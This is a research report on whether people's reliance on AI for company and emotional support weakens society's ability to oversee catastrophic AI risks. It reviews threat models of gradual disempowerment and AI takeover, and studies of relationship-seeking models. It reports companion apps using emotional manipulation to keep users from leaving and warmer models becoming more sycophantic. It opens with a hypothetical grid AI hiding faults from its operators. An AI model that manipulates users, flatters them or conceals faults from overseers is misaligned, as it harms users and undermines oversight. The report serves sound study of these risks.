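# Whether Gradual Relational Harms from AI Weaken Human Oversight of Larger Risks

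## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Many people now turn to artificial intelligence (AI) for comfort, company and personal advice as well as for help with work. Some writers on AI risk worry that this habit harms society as well as the people who form it. If it weakens people's ties with one another and their practice in judging things for themselves, it may also weaken society's ability to notice, agree and act when AI goes badly wrong. The question is whether many small harms to individuals can add up to a loss of this ability large enough to matter when the stakes are catastrophic.

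A hypothetical case illustrates the worry. A man falls out with his sister and discusses it every evening with a chatbot. It will talk at any hour, for as long as he likes, and its replies mostly favor his side. He stops calling the friend who used to tell him when he was being unfair. Nothing terrible happens to him. Two years later, engineers report that an AI system managing part of the power grid has been hiding faults from its operators. The company denies it, and lawmakers have a few weeks to decide whether to order the system offline. Their decision depends partly on what people like him believe, whom those people trust, and whether they still know anyone who will tell them they are wrong.

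In this report, relational harm means damage to a person's ties with other people, or to how the person handles those ties, caused by relying on AI for support, company or advice. The lapsed friendship would count, but a wrong answer about tax law would not, however costly. Oversight capacity is a society's ability to notice that AI is going wrong, agree on a response and carry it out. Larger risks are dangers from AI that could kill very many people or permanently remove human control over society. Definitions of such risks vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential.

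Many groups share the work of overseeing AI. Users and voters complain, sue and stop paying. Legislators write rules, regulators enforce them, and courts decide who pays for damage. Independent experts test models, and the companies that build them can withdraw a product. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a survey of 272 specialists, who held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators, standards organizations) most responsible for addressing AI risks and judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to them. Relational harm happens to users, but officials and engineers hold most of the power to restrain a system. Anyone who argues that relational harm weakens oversight therefore has to explain how damage to users' private lives affects the work of regulators.

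### The argument as a chain

Set out in order, the argument has seven steps:

1. People come to rely on AI for support, company and advice.
2. They have less contact with other people and trust them less.
3. They judge less independently, and less well.
4. Their beliefs become easier to steer.
5. Groups that must decide things together reason worse.
6. The institutions that oversee AI perform worse.
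7. A large danger from AI goes uncorrected, where a healthier society would have caught it.

The steps do not follow one another as strictly as a numbered list suggests. A person with plenty of friends may still hand every hard decision to a chatbot, and a lonely person may think well alone. Weaker ties and weaker judgment are therefore better seen as separate effects of reliance, which both come into play when people deliberate in groups. Evidence against one does not refute the other. The later steps offer no such alternative, because effects on individuals must change how institutions behave before they can affect a large danger.

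Effects also tend to shrink as they pass along a long chain. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the change at each step carries over to the next. A path through all seven steps has six transitions, so only 1/64 of the original change, less than 2%, would reach the end. Real steps might pass on more than half, or even amplify a change, as when a small loss of trust changes the result of a close vote. But a large effect on users does not by itself imply a large effect on the risk of catastrophe, and anyone who claims one has to say where the amplification happens.

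### What a risk factor is

The last step treats relational harm as a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of a catastrophe, for example by weakening the response to it, without being a catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. His standard example is war between great powers, which need not end civilization but would make states less able to cooperate against threats that could.

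A calculation with invented numbers shows how a risk factor works. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous AI failure arises in some period, and *c* the chance that society corrects it in time. Disaster requires an uncorrected failure, so the risk of disaster is *h*(1 − *c*). With *h* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.9, the risk is 0.10 × 0.1, or 1%. If *c* falls to 0.8, the risk doubles to 0.10 × 0.2, or 2%, even though dangerous failures are no more likely than before and society still corrects four in five of them.

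| Chance of correction before | Chance of correction after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

*Invented figures, with the chance of a dangerous failure held at 0.10.*

The proportional change depends on the share of failures that already slip through. When oversight is good, few do, so a modest decline can double the number. When oversight is already poor, the same decline adds the same one percentage point but raises the total by only a fifth. Conversely, if early, visible harm from chatbots frightened a society into watching AI more closely, *c* would rise and the risk would fall.

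The formula holds *h* fixed, but regulators and engineers who catch failures also prevent some from arising, so a weaker society would probably face more failures. It also doesn't specify how much relational harm changes *c*, which is the question in dispute.

Grey and Segerie's "risk amplifiers" are closely similar to risk factors. They are conditions that make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. Grey and Segerie list competitive races, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability, but not damaged relationships. They class the erosion of shared knowledge, and the enfeeblement of people who depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, as risks in their own right. If relational harm were an amplifier in their scheme, it would most plausibly work by making collective action harder.

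### Where the argument came from

The pieces of the chain come from separate works with different targets. One concerns how catastrophes happen. Ord took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", as in the best-known thought experiments about AI, where a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal seizes resources quickly and humans cannot stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long time, until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She compares the process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

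In her account, the buildup is dangerous because local effects compound, critical systems come to depend on AI even if others do not, and changes in one area feed back into the rest. She imagines a 2035 in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic instability and violations of rights all worsen together. Trust falls in this scenario because constant monitoring teaches citizens to censor themselves and deceptive financial products reduce confidence in markets. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the world no longer has the spare capacity to cope.

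Companionship is not among Kasirzadeh's six ingredients. Relational harm might fit the pattern she describes, but she gives no evidence that it does. She also doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie or which signals would warn that a society was nearing one, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) brought AI companions into the argument. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the roles people played in them. The paper starts from the claim that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. AI removes the need for that labor and thought, and deliberate steering then becomes much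 less effective. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues can neglect theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, and a custom that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could get. That limit weakens once AI can produce, spread and select cultural material. One way AI could enter culture is through personal relationships, because it can readily supply the endless affection, patience and understanding that most people can't easily get from others. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI companions replacing coworkers, advisors, romantic partners and therapists. They call this kind of outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but object that it would leave people far less able to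 steer how culture develops, at a time when harmful ideas might spread faster.

They also offer a reason why people might respond late. Societies are slow to develop what they call cultural antibodies, a shared sense of what a new technology can do to you, and the process is painful, as it was with spam, online radicalization and social media addiction. They list "genuinely enchanting digital romantic partners" among the things for which no such understanding yet exists. The comparison also gives some reason for optimism, since the antibodies to spam did eventually form. In their view, even people who see the problem may struggle to act on it, because the systems that ought to restrain one another face the same pressures. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping opinion. If citizens turn to the state to share out the wealth, they come to rely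 on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different mechanism from the seven-step chain. In their account, people can lose influence just because AI does what they used to do, even if nobody's friendships deteriorate. They also treat the loss of influence as the catastrophe itself, whereas a risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely. If AI companions turned out to leave friendships intact, the chain would lose one of its branches, but most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold.

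*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the fullest account of how smaller harms weaken a society's response. A polycrisis is a cluster of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales supports the second claim with a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others.

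Bales gives four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality breed unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as Covid did in Britain, where at the peaks the health system had little spare capacity.
- Wealthy people who can buy protection from the harms have less reason to do anything about them.
- Disinformation, in a world that is changing too fast to follow, leaves people ignorant and distrustful, and makes it harder for them to agree on what the problem is.

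Bales argues that a society in this state would be less likely to recognize that an AI takeover was under way, agree that it had to act, find the right strategy and coordinate to carry it out. These abilities are very nearly the definition of oversight capacity. An AI system might therefore succeed in a weakened society where it would have failed in a healthy one. The same weakness could expose people to dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

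Bales discusses harms that include cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons, accidents, lost wages and concentrated wealth, but not relational harm. Someone who wanted to add it would have to argue that dependence on AI companions also causes the ignorance and distrust that Bales traces to disinformation. Bales also notes the opposite possibility, that a dramatic accident might encourage careful regulation, which might then reduce other harms. Bales deliberately sets this aside because the paper explores how things could go severely wrong, without claiming that they will. The paper concludes that the scenario deserves study, but does not estimate whether alarm or exhaustion would have the stronger effect.

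### If the weakness came first

Kulveit and colleagues begin with societal systems that are "fairly aligned" with what people want. A rival view holds that public reasoning and public institutions were already failing well before people could confide in chatbots, and that their weakness is partly why dependence on AI takes hold so quickly and is so hard to undo. The decline would then be a cause of that dependence as well as one of its later effects.

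The evidence for this view is mostly American. In an international assessment of adult skills, the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. Other scholars dispute how to interpret that result, but if it is roughly right, even a perfectly clear-headed public might fail to get a dangerous AI system shut down.

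Figures like these suggest that the weakness is older than AI companions, but neither includes a measure of AI use, so they don't show that the weakness drives people toward AI. The possible reversal still affects how to read other evidence. If heavy users of AI turn out to be less trusting or more easily swayed than other people, they may have been so before they started, which is why experiments that randomly assign people to use AI are better evidence than surveys. The reversal also affects the remedy, because weaning people off companions would do little for institutions that were failing for other reasons. The two directions could both be true, in which case poor institutions would encourage dependence on AI and that dependence would make the institutions worse.

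### How experts rank it

Specialists in AI risk rate this kind of harm low on one measure and fairly high on another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks and the harm each might do within five years. One was "overreliance and unsafe use", which is defined to include emotional dependence on AI, weakened social ties, and misplaced trust in critical situations such as a medical emergency.

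Overreliance ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but 8th when the same panel picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks topped the list of concerns, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Part of the gap may be because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity (111 did so for overreliance), while everyone could choose top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have found risks outside their own field more salient, or may have considered factors that the severity scale does not fully capture.

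The design of the scale makes that last explanation credible. It covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms, but not friendship or independent judgment. Trust appears only at the catastrophic end, where one example is a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. Five years is also a short time for slow erosion to become noticeable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters than gradual social change.

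The written comments show that the label covers very different harms. One expert described an erosion of judgment that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and affects how people evaluate truth and trust. Another described lawyers who filed briefs full of citations an AI had made up, which could easily cost $10,000 a case. The rank of 20th applies to all of these harms together, so it can't be used as a rank for relational harm alone.

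A low rank for direct harm also doesn't refute a claim about a risk factor, because a risk factor does its damage through other dangers and the experts rated each danger separately. For the same reason, the study doesn't support the chain. Its most alarming finding is that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with practical countermeasures. That figure needs discounting, because "catastrophe" could mean $100 billion in losses, and earlier research on long-range forecasting found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled general forecasters do.

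### A weak and a strong reading

People who say that AI companionship endangers oversight may mean either of two things. On the weak reading, reliance on AI somewhat erodes ties and judgment, and this is a minor cause of worse oversight, alongside inequality, disinformation, underfunded regulators and much else. In the invented figures above, the chance of correction might fall from 0.90 to 0.89, which raises the risk from 1.0% to 1.1%. On the strong reading, the erosion is large enough to decide outcomes, so that a society misses dangers it would otherwise have caught. The chance of correction might then fall from 0.90 to 0.60, which would quadruple the risk to 4%.

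Small, repeatable effects on users, together with a plausible route into institutions, would be enough to support the weak reading. The strong reading requires large, lasting and widespread effects, and some reason to think that the institutions would have coped if people had relied on AI less. Bales considers a similar, stronger claim about polycrisis, that the interactions between harms determine whether a catastrophe happens, and chooses not to rest the argument on it.

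Whether the broader theories are right doesn't settle whether either reading is true. Kasirzadeh could be right that many small harms together can ruin a society's resilience, even if relational harm is among the smallest of them.

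## How people come to rely on AI for emotional support

Relying on AI for comfort, company or personal advice is now common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes by May 2026. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of a representative sample of 2,028 adults in Britain had sought companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the past year. These surveys count people, and the share of messages is much smaller. When economists sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

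### What each figure counts

The American figure includes a lot of casual use. It counts anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. These included romantic chat and company when lonely, but also entertainment, and two-thirds of those counted had used AI "to amuse or entertain themselves". Fewer had asked for advice on personal matters (38%), discussed their feelings (32%) or turned to AI when lonely (20%). Those groups make up roughly 10%, 9% and 5% of all online adults.

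The British question excluded entertainment but covered a full year, so anyone who had turned to a chatbot for support even once counted. Only 8% of the sample used AI this way weekly, and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and its members may well use AI more than the general public does.

The ChatGPT figure of 1.9% is a share of messages, not people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million. The 1.9% appears in a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, which gives another 0.4% for games and role-play.

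A small share of messages can come from a large share of people. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages a month, and 33 of them each write six messages about their private lives. A survey would show that a third of the group confides in AI, but only about 2% of the messages would be on the topic. The share would also be 2% if two people wrote only about their private lives and the other 98 never did, so it can't show whether many people confide in AI occasionally or a few do so constantly. Even 1.9% of more than 2.5 billion messages a day is about 48 million messages.

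The classification may also miss some personal conversations. For example, a request for help writing to an estranged sister could plausibly be classified as "practical guidance", which was among the three most common topics. The data end in July 2025, so the share may have changed since.

| Source | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Any of seven uses, past six months | 27% |
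| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Use when lonely, past six months | about 5% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Company or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

Both surveys left out minors, who may use AI this way more than adults do. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) cites an estimate that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one at least a few times a month.

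People in distress also turn to AI more often. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. People who rely heavily on AI for emotional support will therefore tend to be worse off than others even if AI does them no harm.

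### How the habit starts

Few people seem to seek out an AI companion. Among the British respondents who had turned to AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used companion apps. In the American survey, 83% of those who used AI socially had used ChatGPT, and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. According to Carnegie Mellon research described in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026), many people who start using a general tool for writing or homework drift into using it for emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to, while attachment builds more slowly.

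Volpato and colleagues followed 24 people who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared chat transcripts and then gave interviews. All 24 mentioned convenience. AI answered immediately, even when nobody else was awake, and most participants worried less about privacy or awkwardness than they would have with a person. They trusted the AI more as it seemed to become familiar with their circumstances. Its consistently warm, personal style also seemed to make them less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

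Volpato and colleagues chose people who already confided in AI regularly and excluded anyone taking medication for mental health. Their study explains what frequent users like about AI, but it can't show how many people try confiding in a chatbot and then stop.

Convenience alone could explain all of this. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab investigated whether users also become emotionally dependent. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* recounts that the researchers surveyed roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users, analyzed conversations with the voice version, and randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of the chatbot for 28 days. People who talked to it for longer than the experiment required reported more emotional dependence, more problematic use and less socializing. But the researchers randomized only the version each person used. Participants chose how much extra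 time to spend, and those who were already lonely or dependent may have chosen to spend more.

### Liking, wanting and a dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause, because they controlled how strongly the AI sought a relationship. They drew on a distinction from the psychology of motivation between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone an hour after it stopped being fun. In severe cases, such as gambling or drug addiction, people keep wanting the activity while it ruins their lives. In milder cases, the activity takes up time they might have spent on sleep, exercise or friends.

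To vary the AI's behavior, they used a steering vector, a way of changing a model's character by altering its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before it produces a reply. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each of which set a reply that sought a relationship beside one that avoided it. From these they trained a single list of numbers, *v*, that made the warmer replies more likely when added at one layer and the cooler replies more likely when subtracted. If *h* is the model's normal state at that layer, the steered state is

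*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and discloses more about itself as the conversation goes on. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The model was Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has made public, in its version with 70 billion parameters.

The trials used steering rather than a simpler written instruction such as "be friendly" because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with steering strength (λ), and the replies stayed coherent.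 Sycophancy also rose, from 37% to 89% on a standard test as λ went from −1.5 to +1.5. The trials therefore tested warmth and agreeableness together, and people probably encounter the same combination in commercial products.

Kirk and colleagues then ran two trials between April and June 2025. In the main one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned how relationship-seeking the AI was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or British policy. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

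### What changed in four weeks

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as noticeably more helpful.

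Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster the warmer the AI. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined. People who had used the warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, but those who had used a warm version only once showed no reliable increase a month later.

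These are averages of a few points on self-report scales. Kirk and colleagues also tested behavior by giving people the chance to say goodbye to their AI at the end, which took some extra time. In the four-week trial, 44% of people said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had only one session. However, people with warm versions were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people with cool ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

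People who discussed personal matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, whereas warmth added less than 3. Some of the gap between topics comes from the questions used to measure reliance, since "I wish I could talk to the AI about problems" fits a personal conversation better than a policy debate. Still, the gap widened over the month, which suggests that confiding builds reliance even when the AI isn't especially warm. Memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

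A moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the most engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future companionship. People found the full dose less appealing, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. The same effect may also explain why many users are put off by a companion that declares its love on the first evening, but not by a considerate assistant.

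Commercial models have been moving toward the moderate level of relationship-seeking that attached people most. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another AI score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, which is between Llama's usual manner and the level that attached people most. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible, because developers often tune models on people's preferences in single conversations, where warmth appeals most. AI-assigned scores on test prompts are a rough measure of how a product behaves over months of use, and the study doesn't cover models from 2026.

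Kirk and colleagues detected no improvement in people's emotional or social health from the month of conversations. They combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with others). Users of the warm and cool versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the margins of error rule out average differences much above 0.1 in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but that benefit faded over the weeks.

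This result is evidence against the claim that relationship-seeking AI quickly makes ordinary adults ill or lonely. But it also means that benefits to users can't justify the rise in wanting. In a good friendship, support grows along with attachment, while here people became more attached to the AI without any measurable benefit.

Participants' views of AI also changed. On a scale from tool to friend, they placed the warm versions about 14 points closer to "friend", though on average they still leaned toward "tool". After four weeks with warm versions, people also said that AI assistants in general seemed more conscious, by 11 points, and agreed more that AI really is conscious, by 5 points. This last effect didn't appear after a single session. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious, but a month of short chats had changed their views of AI in general, which could affect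 how they think it should be governed.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

The researchers set the schedule in the trials, but companion apps can influence it. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep using them. Claire Boine, a legal researcher, told Scientific American that within two minutes of downloading the companion app Replika, she received a message saying it missed her and wanted to send her a selfie. Some apps also wait a random time before replying, which makes the reward unpredictable and the app harder to give up.

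In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps and sorted the replies by hand. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The most common kind implied that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted out physically holding the user back.

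The rate varied from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz across five of the apps, and was zero on the sixth, a wellness service called Flourish. The technology therefore doesn't require companion apps to try to keep users from leaving, and the differences probably reflect how each company designs and trains its product.

Manipulative replies to a farewell keep people talking to AI companions for longer. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the polite one. Curiosity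 and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute or so is far from dependence, and in a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and complain about it. Most people who confide in AI also use general assistants, which De Freitas and colleagues did not audit. But users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged. Between 12% and 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked contained a farewell, but more than half of the longest ones did. The tactics are therefore most likely to reach people who already talk to a companion a lot.

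### Whether this is attachment or addiction

Some psychologists think claims about attachment and addiction go well beyond the evidence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that none establishes true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

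The argument that relying on a chatbot need not amount to attachment or addiction rests on strict definitions of both terms. In attachment theory, which grew out of research on infants and their caregivers, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it in distress, draws enough security from it to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's company every day, and even call it a friend, without any of this. Addiction also requires more than frequent use. A person has to lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm. Asking a chatbot for reassurance after a hard day meets neither definition.

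Impram and colleagues also object that researchers group together physically present robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, even though each offers a different experience. They see a wide spectrum of involvement, with no single path from fondness to disorder. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results might equally describe lonely people finding some comfort or people developing a problem.

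Other reviewers have similar doubts. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that researchers have not shown the damage to daily life that would justify a diagnosis of ChatGPT addiction. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) judged 16 of 22 empirical studies to offer only weaker evidence. Part of the problem is that many questionnaires adapt scales for social media or smartphones, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer who would struggle to work without ChatGPT could score as dependent without feeling anything for it. Loose definitions also inflate survey results. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries in which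 at least a third reported some behavior related to attachment, but those behaviors ranged from missing the chatbot to being polite to it.

The records of the review's original literature search no longer exist, so Impram and colleagues had to reconstruct the selection of studies, and they don't present the 12 studies as exhaustive. People may also form attachments to AI even though this hasn't been proven.

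De Freitas holds that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment. The evidence, as summarized by Harvard's D3 Institute, includes a study of 14 Replika users who had worked the app into their daily routines, and another in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) go further, arguing from early clinical observations that behavioral addiction is a suitable framework, especially for people vulnerable to psychosis. Both arguments draw mainly on small or unusual groups, so they may be right about those people but provide little evidence about the typical user.

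Kirk and colleagues' results fit the cautious view fairly well. The researchers measured distress at separation and the wish to discuss problems with the AI, which correspond to two of the four signs, but not whether the AI gave people the confidence to explore. They also point out that their participants didn't behave like addicts. A stronger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the highest level of warmth put people off, and participants could come to want the AI more without their health suffering.

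The chain requires only that people bring AI the problems and confidences they would otherwise have taken to someone else, and healthy people can do that without being addicted. In the Elon survey, 53% of those who used AI socially said they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% had told it things they wouldn't tell anyone else. Whether people are addicted does affect how hard the habit would be to reverse. If they use AI mostly for convenience, they could stop when something better came along, whereas strong attachment would make them resist, as some users did when companies withdrew a model or feature they loved.

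### How many people the worrying pattern covers

Kirk and colleagues sorted their participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency.

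The 23% figure can mislead because anyone whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly could be counted. If both changes were pure noise, about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cool one. When warmth was combined with personal conversations, as it usually is in real AI companions, it was one more for every 11.

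In the British population, that would be a small number of people. Of 1,000 adults, about 40 use AI for company or emotional support every day. If they respond as the participants did to warmth and personal conversation combined, the pattern would appear in roughly four who would not otherwise have shown it. Counting the 80 or so weekly users would give about seven. The estimate could be too low for teenagers and people in crisis, whom the trials didn't represent, and for anyone who talks to AI for hours a day instead of ten minutes. It could be too high if the pattern fades after a month, which the trials were too short to show.

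Asking people directly gives larger numbers. In the Elon survey, 24% of those who used AI socially said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, and 11% said they would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. These groups are about 6% and 3% of American adults online. People would also miss a good doctor, so missing AI does not prove that it is harmful.

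Four adults in 1,000 would be more than 200,000 people in Britain, enough to concern its health services but too few to change how the public as a whole judges AI. Reliance could weaken oversight only if heavy use became much more common, or if AI affected the far larger number of people who confide in it occasionally.

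## Whether AI use displaces human contact and weakens trust between people

The second step of the chain is that people who rely on AI see less of one another and trust one another less. Writers on the subject often conflate these two effects with each other and with loneliness, but each can occur without the others. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Time with other people is a behavior, which researchers can count in hours or conversations. Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. A widow who sees her children every day may still be lonely, and a man with a busy social life may distrust strangers.

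Only generalized trust, meaning trust in strangers, directly affects whether a large society can act together. Suppose a government asks firms and households to stop using a popular AI system until engineers have found a fault in it. Everyone who complies loses something useful, and the sacrifice achieves little unless most others comply too. Nearly all of those others are strangers, so each person's decision depends partly on whether they expect strangers to comply. Loneliness and lost contact could matter indirectly, by making people more suspicious or leaving them with nobody to correct them, but those effects would need separate evidence.

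Researchers have studied loneliness most, contact with other people less, and generalized trust hardly at all.

### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who used it mainly for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control, one day. Because the control group also gave up AI assistants, participants were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants completed surveys before, during and after the two weeks, and on most other days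 answered a few questions about whom they had seen and for how long.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. That is a small change, enough to move a person of average loneliness past about 4% of other people. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations and the sense of having social support by 0.10. In the daily reports, the two-week group also interacted with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over time. The groups did not differ reliably in average time spent socializing over the whole period, although that gap widened too. Both groups worked about the same number of hours. Neither emotional state nor general well-being changed detectably.

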